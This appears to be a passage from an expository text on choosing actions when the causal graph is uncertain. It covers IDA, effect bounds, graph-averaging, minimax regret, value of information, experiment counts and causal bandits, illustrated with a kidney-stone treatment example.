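The simplest way to get a range is to estimate the effect once for each possible graph. Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, proposed IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"), which does this. It uses the PC algorithm to find the Markov equivalence class, lists the sets of variables that could be the direct causes of the action, and estimates the effect while controlling for each set in turn. If a set includes the outcome, then the outcome causes the action in those graphs, so the effect is zero.

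In the kidney-stone graphs an arrow joins every pair of variables, so the equivalence class has six DAGs, one for each causal order.

| Direct causes of treatment | DAGs | Advantage of A (cures per 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −4.6 |
| Z | 1 | +5.4 |
| Cure, with or without Z | 3 | 0 |

The hospital can rule out the last row, because patients recover after treatment and not before. That leaves −4.6 and +5.4. (Maathuis and colleagues designed IDA for Gaussian variables, where each effect is a regression coefficient, but the same steps work with the adjustment formula.)

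With thousands of variables, nobody could list every DAG in the class. IDA doesn't need the full list because it looks only at the lines that touch the action variable. Suppose that variable is X₁, PC leaves the lines X₁–X₂ and X₁–X₄ undirected, and no line joins X₂ and X₄. Then X₂ could cause X₁, X₄ could, or neither could, but not both, because that would create a new unshielded collider at X₁. This gives three alternative sets of variables to control for. Maathuis and colleagues proved that this shortcut finds the same effects as a full list of graphs, though it doesn't count how many graphs imply each one. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extended the method to actions that change several variables at once.

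IDA ranks variables by their smallest absolute effect across all the graphs in the class. If that is above zero, the variable must have some effect. For the hospital, the smallest absolute effect is 4.6, so the choice of treatment matters whichever graph is right, but this doesn't tell the hospital which treatment to choose. The ranking is more useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test.

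Maathuis, Colombo and colleagues (2010) tested IDA on yeast in *Predicting causal effects in large-scale systems from observational data*. They had measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 ordinary cultures and in 234 mutants, each with one gene deleted. They gave IDA only the data from the ordinary cultures and used the mutants to check its predictions. Of IDA's 50 largest predicted effects, 33 were among the largest 10% of effects in the mutants. Random guessing would get about 5, and two standard regression methods got 10 and 8.

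That result is impressive for 63 cultures, but it covers only 50 predictions out of about 1.25 million possible effects. It also measures whether IDA found large effects, not how accurately it estimated them. The researchers recommended testing its predictions experimentally whenever possible.

IDA also inherits PC's mistakes. On the 700 kidney-stone patients, PC would delete the line between treatment and cure and wrongly make Z a collider. Treatment would then have no direct causes in the graph, so IDA would give only the raw difference of −4.6 and leave out the +5.4. To guard against such mistakes, an analyst could consider several equivalence classes. Kang, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery*, run PC many times with random changes to its test results and build a region that, with enough data, contains the true class with a chosen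 probability. The analyst could then apply IDA to every class in the region.

### Sure, forbidden and uncertain arrows

The graphs an expert considers possible rarely form an equivalence class. A surgeon may be certain about some arrows, certain that others are impossible, and unsure about the rest. In *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) let the user label each arrow sure, forbidden or uncertain, then search for the lowest and highest effect among all the DAGs that fit the labels.

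One example has four variables and three certain arrows. X₁ may or may not cause X₃, and X₁ and X₄ may be connected in either direction or not at all. That makes six combinations, but one contains a cycle, so five DAGs remain and a computer can try them all. With more uncertain arrows, the number of graphs soon becomes too large for this. The method then treats each uncertain arrow as an adjustable number and changes these numbers step by step to lower the estimated effect, with a penalty for cycles. It then repeats the process to raise the estimated effect.

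In simulations with linear effects, the bounds from the two versions of this search contained the true effect 97% and 100% of the time. They were also about two and a half times as wide as they needed to be, partly because Padh and colleagues widened them to allow for sampling error. The search can also stop too early and miss the true lowest or highest effect.

They also applied the method to data on 747 children from a trial of home visits for babies with low birth weight. The information about the mothers and children was real, but the outcomes were simulated, so the true effect of the visits was known to be 4.7. They ran the PC algorithm with the variables in ten different orders, and treated arrows that appeared every time as certain and arrows that never appeared as forbidden. The resulting bounds on the effect were 2.4 and 7.2. Each bound had a standard deviation of about 2, so a decision-maker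 who needed an effect of at least 2 to justify the cost could not rely on the lower bound.

Running PC in ten orders doesn't protect against an error that PC makes in every order. With the kidney-stone figures, this procedure would forbid an arrow from treatment to cure, although both of the hospital's graphs include one. The method also assumes there are no hidden confounders, though Padh and colleagues acknowledge that in practice there virtually always are.

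### Adding sampling error

The two possible effects of A are estimates. With 700 patients, the 95% confidence interval for A's advantage runs from −1.2 to 12.0 points if Z is like stone size, and from −10.5 to 1.3 if Z is like blood pressure. With 70,000 patients and the same cure rates, the intervals would run from 4.7 to 6.0 and from −5.2 to −4.0. The hospital would be confident that the treatments differ by about 4 points or more, but it still wouldn't know which is better.

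Zhao (2026) proves in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* that, for linear Gaussian models, all the intervals reported together contain the true effect at least as often as the confidence level requires. Their total length also shrinks as the sample grows. A single interval can't do both, because covering the effect under either graph would require it to run from −5.2 to 6.0, including values near zero that neither graph allows.

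Sometimes another variable can tell the graphs apart. Suppose the hospital records whether the keyhole equipment was available each day, and this directly affects only the choice of treatment. Availability will then be associated with Z if Z is a result of treatment, but not if Z is stone size. But if availability barely affects the choice of treatment, the data can't distinguish the graphs and a single interval has to stay long. Zhao calls a weak arrow of this kind, from equipment to treatment, malignant. A weak arrow between Z and treatment is benign, because the two graphs give almost the same effect when Z and treatment are almost unrelated.

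Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models*, construct confidence regions for a causal effect that account for uncertainty about the graph. They test every possible effect size and keep each one that is consistent with the data under at least one graph. The resulting region might be "zero, or between 0.2 and 0.5", which means the data haven't ruled out a graph in which the action has no effect.

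The usual alternative is to pick one graph and trust it. In *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models*, Strieder, Freidling and colleagues (2021) point out that this can fail badly even with two variables. If X has a weak effect on Y, an algorithm will choose Y → X almost half the time, and the analyst will then report an effect of exactly zero with no uncertainty. Repeating the procedure on resampled data doesn't solve the problem. In Strieder and Drton's simulations with six variables, 95% intervals from resampling contained the true effect as little as 70% of the time. Their own confidence regions contained it at least 98% of the time.

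The method assumes linear effects and Gaussian noise with the same variance for every variable, so it doesn't apply to categorical data like the kidney-stone table. It also gets slow as the number of variables grows. Twelve variables allow more than 10²⁶ DAGs. The method needs to consider only the 479 million causal orders, but it still relies on shortcuts that discard most of them early.

Bounds and confidence regions are enough to decide only if the same action is best under every effect they contain. In the kidney stone example, the best action depends on which effect is true, so the hospital needs another way to choose.

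### Weighing the graphs

Let p be the probability that Z is like stone size. The average loss from each treatment, in cures per 100 patients, is the regret from choosing it wrongly times the probability that it is the wrong choice:

A: (1 − p) × 4.6  B: p × 5.4

These are equal when p = 4.6 / (4.6 + 5.4) = 0.46. Above that, A is the better choice.

The same reasoning works for any number of graphs and actions. Let L(a, G) be the expected loss from action a if graph G is true. Since exactly one graph on the list is true, the overall expected loss is the loss under each graph multiplied by that graph's probability and added up. The best action is the one that minimises

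Σ_G P(G | data) · L(a, G)

This rule often gives the same answer as trusting the most probable graph. In the A/B example, the two give different answers only when p is between 0.46 and 0.5, and the difference is never more than 0.4 cures per 100.

Averaging matters more when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the hospital considers the complications of open surgery as bad as losing three cures per 100. A's advantage then falls to 2.4 if Z is like stone size, and its disadvantage grows to 7.6 if Z is like blood pressure, so A is the better choice only if p is above 0.76. At p = 0.6, a hospital that considered only the more probable graph would choose A and lose an average of 3.0 cures per 100, compared with 1.4 if it chose B.

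Kaptein compared the two rules in 6,400 simulations with two variables. In each, X caused Y or Y caused X with equal probability, and the decision-maker chose how strongly to act on X. He estimated the probability of X → Y by resampling the data 100 times and counting how often a discovery method preferred that direction. Averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103. For comparison, when the effect was large and linear and acting carried a small penalty, doing nothing gave a loss about 1.1 higher than acting correctly. The benefit of averaging was greatest in small samples, where the direction was hardest to determine.

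The simulations probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The loss formula counts the action penalty twice, once in determining the ideal action and again in scoring the chosen one. This double counting favors small actions, which averaging tends to produce.

Kaptein also proves that no other rule has a lower expected loss, provided that the probabilities are right and the true graph is one of the candidates. His lower bound on the gain from averaging can't be right as stated. At p = 0.6 in the original A/B example, both rules choose A, so the gain is zero, but his formula gives a positive minimum.

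### Averaging losses or averaging actions

As a shortcut, Kaptein's simulations average the actions that would be best under each graph, instead of averaging each action's losses across the graphs. If a programme should run for ten weeks under one graph and zero weeks under the other, and each graph has probability 0.5, the shortcut gives five weeks.

The shortcut is valid for the kind of loss he used. Suppose X has effect E on Y under X → Y and no effect under Y → X, and the loss from action a is ½(effect − a)² + λa², where λ is the penalty on acting. The best action is E/(1 + 2λ) under X → Y and zero under Y → X. If X → Y has probability p, the action that minimises the expected loss is pE/(1 + 2λ), which is the average of those two actions weighted by the probabilities of the graphs.

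With other losses, the average of two good actions can be a bad one. Kaptein gives an example in which an action succeeds only if its effect, in either direction, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, each unit of the action raises the outcome by 1 under one graph and lowers it by 1 under the other, and the best actions under the two graphs are +10 and −10. If the graphs are equally probable, the average action is zero, which fails under both.

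He presents this as a failure of averaging over graphs, but only averaging actions fails here. Someone who averaged the losses instead would choose either +10 or −10, since each succeeds under both graphs.

Reporting an average effect can be just as misleading. If p is 0.5, A's average advantage is 0.4 cures per 100, but neither graph gives a figure close to that. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) recommends separating the uncertainty within each graph from the differences between graphs. With 70,000 patients, the sampling error under either graph would be less than one point, but the two graphs' estimates would still differ by ten points.

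### Where the probabilities come from

Under Bayes' rule, a graph's probability after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how well it predicted the data. The stone-size and blood-pressure graphs can fit any table equally well. Unless the analyst's other assumptions favour one of them, the data leave their relative probabilities unchanged, so a hospital that gave each graph a 50% probability beforehand would still do so after a million patients.

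Giving every graph the same probability doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on which graphs are counted. If the hospital gives equal probability to the two graphs it is considering, p is 0.5 and A is the better choice. If it gives equal probability to all six DAGs in the equivalence class, B is better by 4.6 under two of them, A is better by 5.4 under one, and A and B are equally good under the other three. On average, B is then better by 0.6.

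Discovery methods that use the shapes of the distributions can supply probabilities, but only with added assumptions. Kaptein's simulated data had the curved effects or uneven noise that his two methods could use. He notes that there is no general way to compute the probability of a graph, and he ran no simulations with a binary treatment because no method handles one well enough. Resampling measures how often an algorithm returns a graph, not the probability that the graph is true. If an algorithm makes the same mistake in 95 of 100 resampled datasets, the wrong graph gets a probability of 95%.

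In the kidney stone example, the probability p has to come from someone who knows how the hospital works, but it doesn't have to be exact. If a surgeon says p is between 0.6 and 0.9, that is enough to justify A, because the whole range is above 0.46. If several surgeons give answers between 0.3 and 0.7, averaging them to 0.5 would hide their disagreement without settling the choice.

### Preparing for the worst

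Economists distinguish decisions under uncertainty, where enough data of the same kind would reveal the effect, from decisions under ambiguity, where such data would only narrow the effect to a range. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) traces the distinction to the economist Charles Manski. The hospital faces both, but with data on 70,000 patients, only the ambiguity would remain.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that scientists don't need to choose one hypothesis among those that fit the evidence, though they often do. He knows of no good reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he notes that people who discuss simplicity rarely ask whether choosing the simplest hypothesis leads to better decisions. In any case, we can't use simplicity to choose between the stone-size and blood-pressure graphs,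 because both have three arrows.

He also objects to the medical convention of keeping the existing treatment unless a new one is significantly better. With 700 patients, the difference between A and B isn't significant under either graph, so the hospital would keep whichever treatment it already used. The convention doesn't account for how many cures the hospital might lose.

Manski's alternative is to choose an action that does reasonably well under every remaining hypothesis. The two common ways to do this are maximin, which chooses the action whose worst outcome is best, and minimax regret, which chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. To show the difference, the table adds an invented treatment C that cures 78.5% of patients under either graph.

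| | Cured if Z is like stone size | Cured if Z is like blood pressure | Lowest cure rate | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83.3% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 4.6 |
| B | 77.9% | 82.6% | 77.9% | 5.4 |
| C | 78.5% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 4.8 |

Without C, both rules choose A, although its margin under maximin is only about one patient per thousand. With C available, maximin chooses C, because its worst outcome is half a point better than A's, but this choice gives up 4.8 points if Z is like stone size. Minimax regret still chooses A. Averaging would never choose C, since either A or B has a better average for any value of p.

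Minimax regret has its own odd feature, which is that an option the hospital rejects can change its choice between the other two. Suppose that instead of C there is a treatment D that cures 84% of patients if Z is like blood pressure but only 60% if Z is like stone size. D's largest regret is 23 points, so the hospital rejects it. But D's 84% cure rate raises A's largest regret to 6.0 points while B's remains 5.4, so the hospital switches from A to B.

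The hospital can reduce its largest regret by using both treatments. If it gives A to a share s of patients, it loses (1 − s) × 5.4 cures per 100 patients if Z is like stone size and s × 4.6 if Z is like blood pressure. The two losses are equal at s = 0.54, where each is about 2.5, roughly half the largest regret from giving everyone A. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that with two options and real ambiguity about which is better, the minimax-regret choice is always a split of this kind, if splitting is allowed.

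Some patients would object to having their treatment chosen at random. But if the hospital recorded the results, random assignment would also serve as a trial that could show which treatment is better.

Critics consider worst-case reasoning too cautious. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954 but later decided that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Many researchers still want a single estimate. Manski replies that a wide range may be all the evidence supports, and that a narrower one would rest on less credible assumptions.

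The criticism applies more to maximin, which selects C for a gain of half a point in the worst case. Minimax regret accounts for what the hospital could lose by being either too cautious or too bold. But it ignores probabilities, so a graph everybody considers unlikely has as much influence as one everybody believes. If the surgeons have good grounds for saying that p is at least 0.9, the hospital has little reason to ignore their estimate.

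### If the true graph is not on the list

All three approaches depend on which graphs somebody has thought of. Suppose that experienced surgeons performed most of the open operations, and that A really cures 8 fewer patients per 100 than B. Neither of the hospital's two graphs includes the surgeon's experience. The table shows what each approach does before and after the hospital adds a third graph that includes it, with a probability of 5%. The stone-size graph stays at 60%, and the blood-pressure graph falls from 40% to 35%.

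| Approach | What it needs | Without the true graph | With the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | a list of graphs | −4.6 to 5.4 | −8 to 5.4 |
| Averaging | a list, losses and probabilities | chooses A | chooses A |
| Minimax regret | a list and losses | chooses A | chooses B |

If the true graph is not among the candidates, the bounds exclude the true effect, and minimax regret puts A's maximum loss at 4.6 cures per 100 when the actual loss is 8. Averaging gives the true graph a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, however much data the hospital collects.

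Adding the graph corrects the bounds and makes B the minimax-regret choice. A is still the choice under averaging, which is reasonable if 5% is a fair estimate but a serious mistake otherwise. However, the sensitivity of minimax regret can also be a weakness, because anyone can change the decision by adding a graph under which the current choice has a large enough regret.

The hospital could avoid listing graphs by making no assumption about why each patient got their treatment. This applies a method Manski describes for missing data, where the missing data are the results patients would have had with the other treatment. Of the 700 patients, 350 had A and 273 of those recovered. A's cure rate for everyone would be 39.0% if none of the other 350 patients would have recovered with it, and 89.0% if all of them would have. For B, the rates would be 41.3% and 91.3%.

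A's advantage could therefore be anything from −52.3 to 47.7 points. Apart from sampling error, this range holds for any hidden confounder. But ranges calculated this way for a success-or-failure outcome always include zero, so they can never show that one treatment is better. The largest regret is now 52.3 points for A and 47.7 for B, so minimax regret chooses B, as does maximin. With the two-graph list, both rules chose A from the same data. The hospital's assumptions about which graphs are possible can therefore matter more than its choice between these two rules.

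### When to refer the decision to a person

An automated system can act without help if the same action is best under every graph on a credible list. If the hospital thinks the complications of open surgery are as bad as losing six cures per 100, the system can recommend B without knowing what Z is. If the best action depends on the graph, the system can still act when little is at stake, or when people who know the hospital agree on probabilities that are well away from the break-even point.

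A decision-maker should abstain if the recommendation depends on a probability that nobody can justify, or if the list of graphs omits a plausible one. Bounds that include both positive and negative effects are a warning, but they don't by themselves require a referral, since one graph may be very unlikely. Disagreement between averaging and minimax regret is another warning, because the choice then depends on how far to trust the probabilities.

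Referral also has a downside. Suppose that asking a surgeon is as bad as losing one cure per 100 patients, and that the surgeon can say for certain what Z is. At p = 0.6, choosing A without asking loses 1.8 cures per 100 patients on average, so the system should ask. At p = 0.95, it loses only 0.2, so the system should choose A without asking. If the surgeon would only look at the same table, asking would gain nothing at either probability.

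The system should ask the surgeon the question whose answer would distinguish the graphs, such as whether doctors knew Z before they chose the treatment. If it gave only a confidence score, the surgeon would not know what to check. If the same graph applies to all the patients, one answer is enough, and the hospital doesn't need to refer each case separately.

Patients may need treatment before anyone knows which graph is right. Abstaining then means giving them the hospital's default treatment, which can also be wrong. If the default is B and Z turns out to be like stone size, the hospital cures 5.4 fewer patients per 100 than it could have until the question is answered.

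## When is it worth testing the graph or running an experiment?

Before choosing a treatment, a hospital that can't tell which of two graphs is right can check each one against the records it already has, which costs almost nothing. If it still can't tell, it can collect more records, measure something new or run an experiment. Those steps cost money and take time, so they make sense only if the result could change the choice of treatment and enough patients would benefit.

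### Checking the independences

An analyst who tests the independences that a graph implies has to decide how many failures are too many. A large graph may imply hundreds of independences, and some will fail by chance or because the tests are unreliable. If a graph is true, tests at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the independences it implies. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) reports higher rejection rates at this level for three graphs that researchers treat as roughly correct: 8% for a protein network, 22% for a cloud application and 50% for a graph of what determines a car's fuel consumption.

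Eulig and colleagues therefore keep the graph's shape, shuffle the variable names among its positions at random, and count the failures in each shuffled graph. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled graphs have as few failures as the original, the original is significantly better than random. All three graphs passed this test, but on the protein data, the graphs that NOTEARS and another discovery algorithm produced did not.

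Doing better than random was surprisingly hard. On all three datasets, simulated experts who knew every arrow among 80% of the variables and guessed the rest still failed on average. The test takes less than an hour for a graph with 200 variables.

Some graphs are too small or too dense to test this way. In the lung-damage example, two of the 24 ways to assign four names to four positions reproduce the original graph, because the gene and smoking are interchangeable. Even the true graph would therefore tie with 8% of its shuffled versions, above the 5% threshold. The kidney-stone graphs imply no independences, so there is nothing to test. Eulig and colleagues check for this by measuring how many shuffled graphs are Markov equivalent to the original.

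Independence tests also can't reject a wrong graph that is Markov equivalent to the true one, so they won't help the hospital choose between its two graphs.

### Comparing graphs of different variables

If the graph came from an algorithm, the analyst can rerun the algorithm on different subsets of the variables and check whether the results contradict each other. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) proposes this as a way to evaluate an algorithm when nobody knows the true graph.

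For the house whose boiler exactly offsets the weather, running the PC algorithm on outdoor cold, boiler output and indoor temperature gives a graph in which indoor temperature affects the boiler. If we replace outdoor cold with whether somebody is cooking, which warms the room but doesn't affect the boiler, PC returns a graph in which the boiler affects indoor temperature, because boiler output and cooking are independent and both are associated with indoor temperature. The two graphs can't both be right. Collecting more rows would not have exposed the mistake, because PC would return the same two graphs.

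On 100 simulated datasets, when an algorithm contradicted itself more often, its output tended to be further from the true graph. The correlation was 0.52 after adjusting for the density of the true graphs. When Faller and colleagues used the contradictions to choose between two settings of an algorithm, they picked the better setting for 68 datasets and the worse one for 28.

A contradiction shows that the algorithm's assumptions failed or that the sample was too small. It doesn't show which graph is wrong, since the algorithm may have got the full graph right and a smaller one wrong. Consistency alone proves little. An algorithm that ranked variables by an arbitrary rule, then drew an arrow and a hidden confounder between every pair, would never contradict itself, but nobody could use its graph to estimate an effect.

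### Learning from a single breakdown

When part of a system breaks down, the failure acts like an intervention on that part, so it can sometimes distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) presents a test based on the principle that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones.

Suppose a website's database fails. During the failure, the server is slower than in all but 1 in 100,000 ordinary minutes, and pages load more slowly than in all but 1 in 100. This fits the graph database → server → pages, because a disturbance normally weakens as it spreads and mixes with other sources of noise. Under the reversed chain, pages → server → database, a 1-in-100 delay in the pages would have caused a 1-in-100,000 delay in the server. If the server was working normally, the chance of that is roughly 1 in 1,000. Correcting for having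 two working components to check gives a p-value of about 0.002. Data from a single minute of the failure is therefore enough to reject the reversed chain, even though the two chains are Markov equivalent.

The engineers need to know which component failed, or at least how many could have failed. They also can't use extreme values of the variables they are testing to pick the event, since that would bias the result. The simplest version of the test, which scores each variable separately, is valid only if no two variables are joined by more than one path. A breakdown mainly tests the part of the graph it affects, so the database failure would reveal little about components that kept working normally.

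Orchard and colleagues applied the test to PetShop, a cloud application. Engineers often reverse the arrows in the map of which service calls which and use the result as a causal graph of delays and errors. This graph did better than random graphs on the permutation test, but the outlier tests rejected it for almost every anomaly during heavy traffic. They rejected the graph of the light tunnel built by Gamella and colleagues no more often than chance would predict. So a graph can be much better than a random one and still be wrong about how a fault spreads.

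### More rows or more variables?

*Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether collecting more of the same data could help when the existing data don't settle a decision. The method takes the graph as given but allows for hidden confounders, so even unlimited data may give only bounds on the effect.

The method first finds the range of probability tables compatible with the sample. For each table, it computes the lowest and highest effect that the graph allows. The outer range contains every effect possible under at least one table. The inner range contains only the effects possible under all of them, so more observations of the same variables are unlikely to rule these out. If the outer range is entirely above or below zero, the choice is clear. If the inner range includes zero, the analyst needs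 to measure another variable or run an experiment. Otherwise, more observations of the same variables may help.

In a simulation by Rahman and colleagues with a true effect of 0.24, 1,000 rows gave an inner range of −0.26 to 0.56, so more rows would not have helped. They then added an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through its effect on the treatment. The inner range shrank to between 0.02 and 0.44. With a second instrument and 10,000 rows, the outer range was above zero at 90% confidence, though not at 95%.

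They also used records of 92,000 families to study how having more than two children affects whether mothers work. Their instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. The inner range was about −0.57 to 0.36 when they used all 92,000 families but not the instrument, and −0.33 to 0.22 when they used the instrument and only 2,000 families. Neither range settles even the direction of the effect, but adding one well-chosen variable to the 2,000 families narrowed the range more than adding 90,000 families would have.

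An instrument is valid only if certain arrows are missing from the graph, so Rahman and colleagues used a simulation to test what happens when the graph is wrong. They added false arrows from the instruments to the outcome.

| Graph | Outer range | Inner range |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.01 to 0.41 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| One false arrow | −0.23 to 0.59 | −0.16 to 0.52 |
| Two false arrows | −0.35 to 0.67 | −0.32 to 0.64 |

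The data were already good enough to act on with the true graph, but with either wrong graph the analyst would conclude that more rows were useless and start looking for new variables. Rahman and colleagues didn't test missing arrows, which are likely to be more dangerous. If an instrument affects the outcome directly and the graph leaves that arrow out, the range may be too narrow and exclude the true effect.

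### What the answer is worth

Suppose the hospital thinks the stone-size and blood-pressure graphs are equally likely. Its best choice is then A, which loses 2.3 cures per 100 patients on average. Knowing the true graph would avoid this loss, so finding out is worth up to that many cures. Decision theorists call this the value of information. For a hospital that treats 500 such patients a year, it is between 11 and 12 cures a year.

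An unreliable answer is worth less. If a surgeon's recollection of what Z meant is right 80% of the time, following it reduces the average loss from 2.3 to 1.0 cures per 100, so asking is worth 1.3 cures per 100. If the surgeon is right only 54% of the time, asking is worth nothing, because the hospital would do no better by following the answer than by choosing A regardless.

The hospital's records are probably the easiest source to check. If they show that doctors knew Z before choosing the treatment, the blood-pressure graph is wrong. If they show that Z didn't exist until afterwards, the stone-size graph is wrong. The analyst should look for when Z took its value, which may be earlier than when it was recorded. For example, a surgeon might record the size of a stone after removing it, but the stone was that size before the treatment.

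The hospital could also randomise the treatment and compare cure rates. This needs no graph, because randomising removes every arrow into the treatment, including those from hidden confounders. The trial would need about 840 to 1,170 patients on each treatment, depending on which graph is true, to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. But the hospital doesn't need a significant result to choose the better treatment. With 250 patients on each, the better treatment would have the higher cure rate in the trial about 94% of the time under the stone-size graph and 90% under the other.

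Such a trial with 500 people would lose only about one more cure than giving them all A, because splitting them evenly loses 2.5 cures per 100 on average, compared with 2.3. Afterwards, the average loss would fall from 2.3 to about 0.4 per 100, which would make up for the lost cure within about 55 more patients. The hospital would also have to pay for running the trial.

A much smaller trial might be enough to identify the graph. In the records, 77% of patients on B have the lower value of Z, compared with 25% of those on A. A randomised trial would show the same gap if Z is a result of treatment, and no gap apart from chance if Z is stone size. With 25 patients on each treatment, the hospital would have more than a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large, and it could then use the 700 existing records to estimate cure rates. The smaller trial is enough only if one of the two graphs is right.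 If an experienced surgeon did most of the open operations, the trial would still show what Z is, but the estimate from the old records would be wrong, a risk the larger trial avoids.

### How many experiments identify a whole graph?

The small trial works because any variable still associated with a randomised one must be its effect. If an association disappears after randomisation, it came from an arrow in the other direction or from a common cause.

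In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) showed that N − 1 experiments, each randomising one variable, are enough to identify every arrow among N variables. In the worst case, no strategy can do this with fewer.

Randomising many variables at once takes far fewer experiments than randomising them one at a time. To find the direction of an arrow between two variables, an experiment must randomise one of them but not the other. Suppose there are eight variables, numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. One experiment randomises the four whose first digit is 1, another the four whose second digit is 1, and a third the four whose last digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, at least one experiment randomises one variable and not the other. Adding one dataset with no intervention shows which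 pairs have an arrow between them. That makes four datasets, compared with seven experiments when randomising one variable at a time. In general, about log₂(N) + 1 datasets are enough for N variables, so 64 variables need seven. If researchers can randomise at most eight of the 64 at a time, they need 19.

These counts assume no hidden confounders, feedback or selection bias, and enough data in each experiment to identify every independence correctly. They also assume that researchers can randomise any variable, but a hospital cannot assign stone sizes to patients. Eberhardt and colleagues describe the counts as the lowest of worst-case bounds and point out that a few large experiments may cost more than many small ones.

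Few decisions require the whole graph, and one trial can measure the effect of treatment on cure. When there are many possible actions, Zhang and colleagues choose each experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty about which action is best, giving most weight to actions that already look promising. They don't run experiments to estimate arrow strengths that don't affect the choice.

### Learning while acting

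Advertisers and website owners often can't separate experiments from ordinary business, because every trial of a bad action loses money. Causal bandits suit this situation because they learn from the rewards of their own actions, but most early versions needed the graph in advance. *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (Lu, Meisami and Tewari, 2021) presents algorithms that don't need it and that beat ordinary bandits, which ignore causes, on trees and some other kinds of graph. It also proves that without certain conditions, no algorithm can do better than an ordinary bandit.

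A bandit does not always have to learn the whole graph. If there are no hidden confounders and the bandit can set any variables, its best option is to set all the direct causes of the reward to their best values. *Causal Bandits without Graph Learning* (2023) therefore gives an algorithm that looks only for those direct causes. On large classes of graphs, the number of interventions it needs grows more slowly than the number of variables.

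Hidden confounders change which variables are worth setting. In an example from *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu, 2024), the graph is X₁ → X₂ → Y, where each variable is 0 or 1 and Y is the reward. A hidden coin toss determines whether X₂ is the opposite of X₁, and the same toss determines whether Y is the opposite of X₂. The two reversals cancel, so Y always equals X₁, and setting X₁ to 1 always earns a reward of 1. But if the bandit sets X₂, the coin still reverses Y half the time, so the average reward is only 0.5. A bandit that set only X₂, the direct cause of the reward, would therefore lose an average of 0.5 per round, however long it ran.

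Elahi and colleagues prove that the bandit algorithm has to learn the arrows among the direct and indirect causes of the reward, every hidden confounder between the reward and those causes, and some of the hidden confounders among the causes themselves. It doesn't need the rest of the graph. If the reward has ten causes in total, direct and indirect, the algorithm has to test between 10 and 55 pairs of variables for hidden confounders, depending on the graph. Their algorithm learns the required part of the graph first, then runs an ordinary bandit on the actions that could still be best.

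Even learning the direct causes can be a waste. Shahverdikondori, Etesami and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits*, construct cases in which taking the highest-reward actions gives no information about the graph. For example, a machine might have 20 switches that stay off unless turned on, and an engineer who can set two at a time. The machine pays out only when switches 1 and 2 are on, and turning on both also turns on the other 18. Once she finds this pair, she can collect the full reward every round. But with every switch on, she can't tell whether the payout depends on switches 1 and 2 or on two of the others. To find out, she would have to try pairs that pay nothing.

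Shahverdikondori and colleagues prove that in such cases, a bandit that becomes certain of the direct causes as fast as possible has regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Their algorithms skip this step and, in experiments, had as little as a twentieth of the regret of earlier methods.

Knowing the direct causes in advance would still be valuable. With 20 switches, there are 760 ways to set two of them, but only four ways to set a known pair. By the formula in Shahverdikondori and colleagues, not knowing the pair can multiply the worst-case regret by about seven, ignoring constants. Knowing how the switches affect each other, but not which ones affect the payout, doesn't improve the worst case. These results assume no hidden confounders and no simplifying structure such as linear effects. The conflict between earning and learning is probably weaker in practice, because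 in most systems the other variables fluctuate by themselves, which shows whether they matter without an experiment.

When each trial is expensive, such as a batch in a factory, engineers often use Bayesian optimisation. It predicts the outcome of every possible setting and how uncertain each prediction is, then tries a setting that looks promising or informative. The causal version uses a graph to narrow down which variables to set and to make initial predictions from observational data. The survey *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared seven causal methods with a non-causal one on 13 simulated tasks. No method was best throughout, and the non-causal one was competitive in several settings, even though the causal methods that needed a graph generally received the correct one. Rankings changed substantially when the graph was wrong or left out variables.

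Huang and colleagues distinguish between not being able to compute an effect and computing it from a wrong graph. If the graph is right but the effect can't be computed from the data, a sound method starts with no firm prediction and updates its estimate as trial results come in. A wrong graph can produce an initial estimate that looks precise but is wrong. Suppose the hospital has 70,000 records, wrongly treats Z as stone size, and gives the resulting estimate the same weight as evidence from a trial. Its initial estimate favours A by 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 0.3. If B is really better by 4.6 points, the hospital would need to randomise roughly 70,000 patients to bring the combined estimate down to zero. If it ignored the old records, it would probably find the better treatment with 500 randomised patients.

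### When nobody can run the experiment

Many graphs are uncertain because the experiment that would settle them can't be run. Researchers may not assign people to smoke, and doctors can't withhold a treatment they know saves lives. Faller and colleagues add that an experiment may be too expensive, or may be ill-defined, as a trial of raising total cholesterol would be.

Trials of rare outcomes need to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug doubles a risk of 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. Engineers face a similar problem because they can't repeat failures on a live system to collect more examples.

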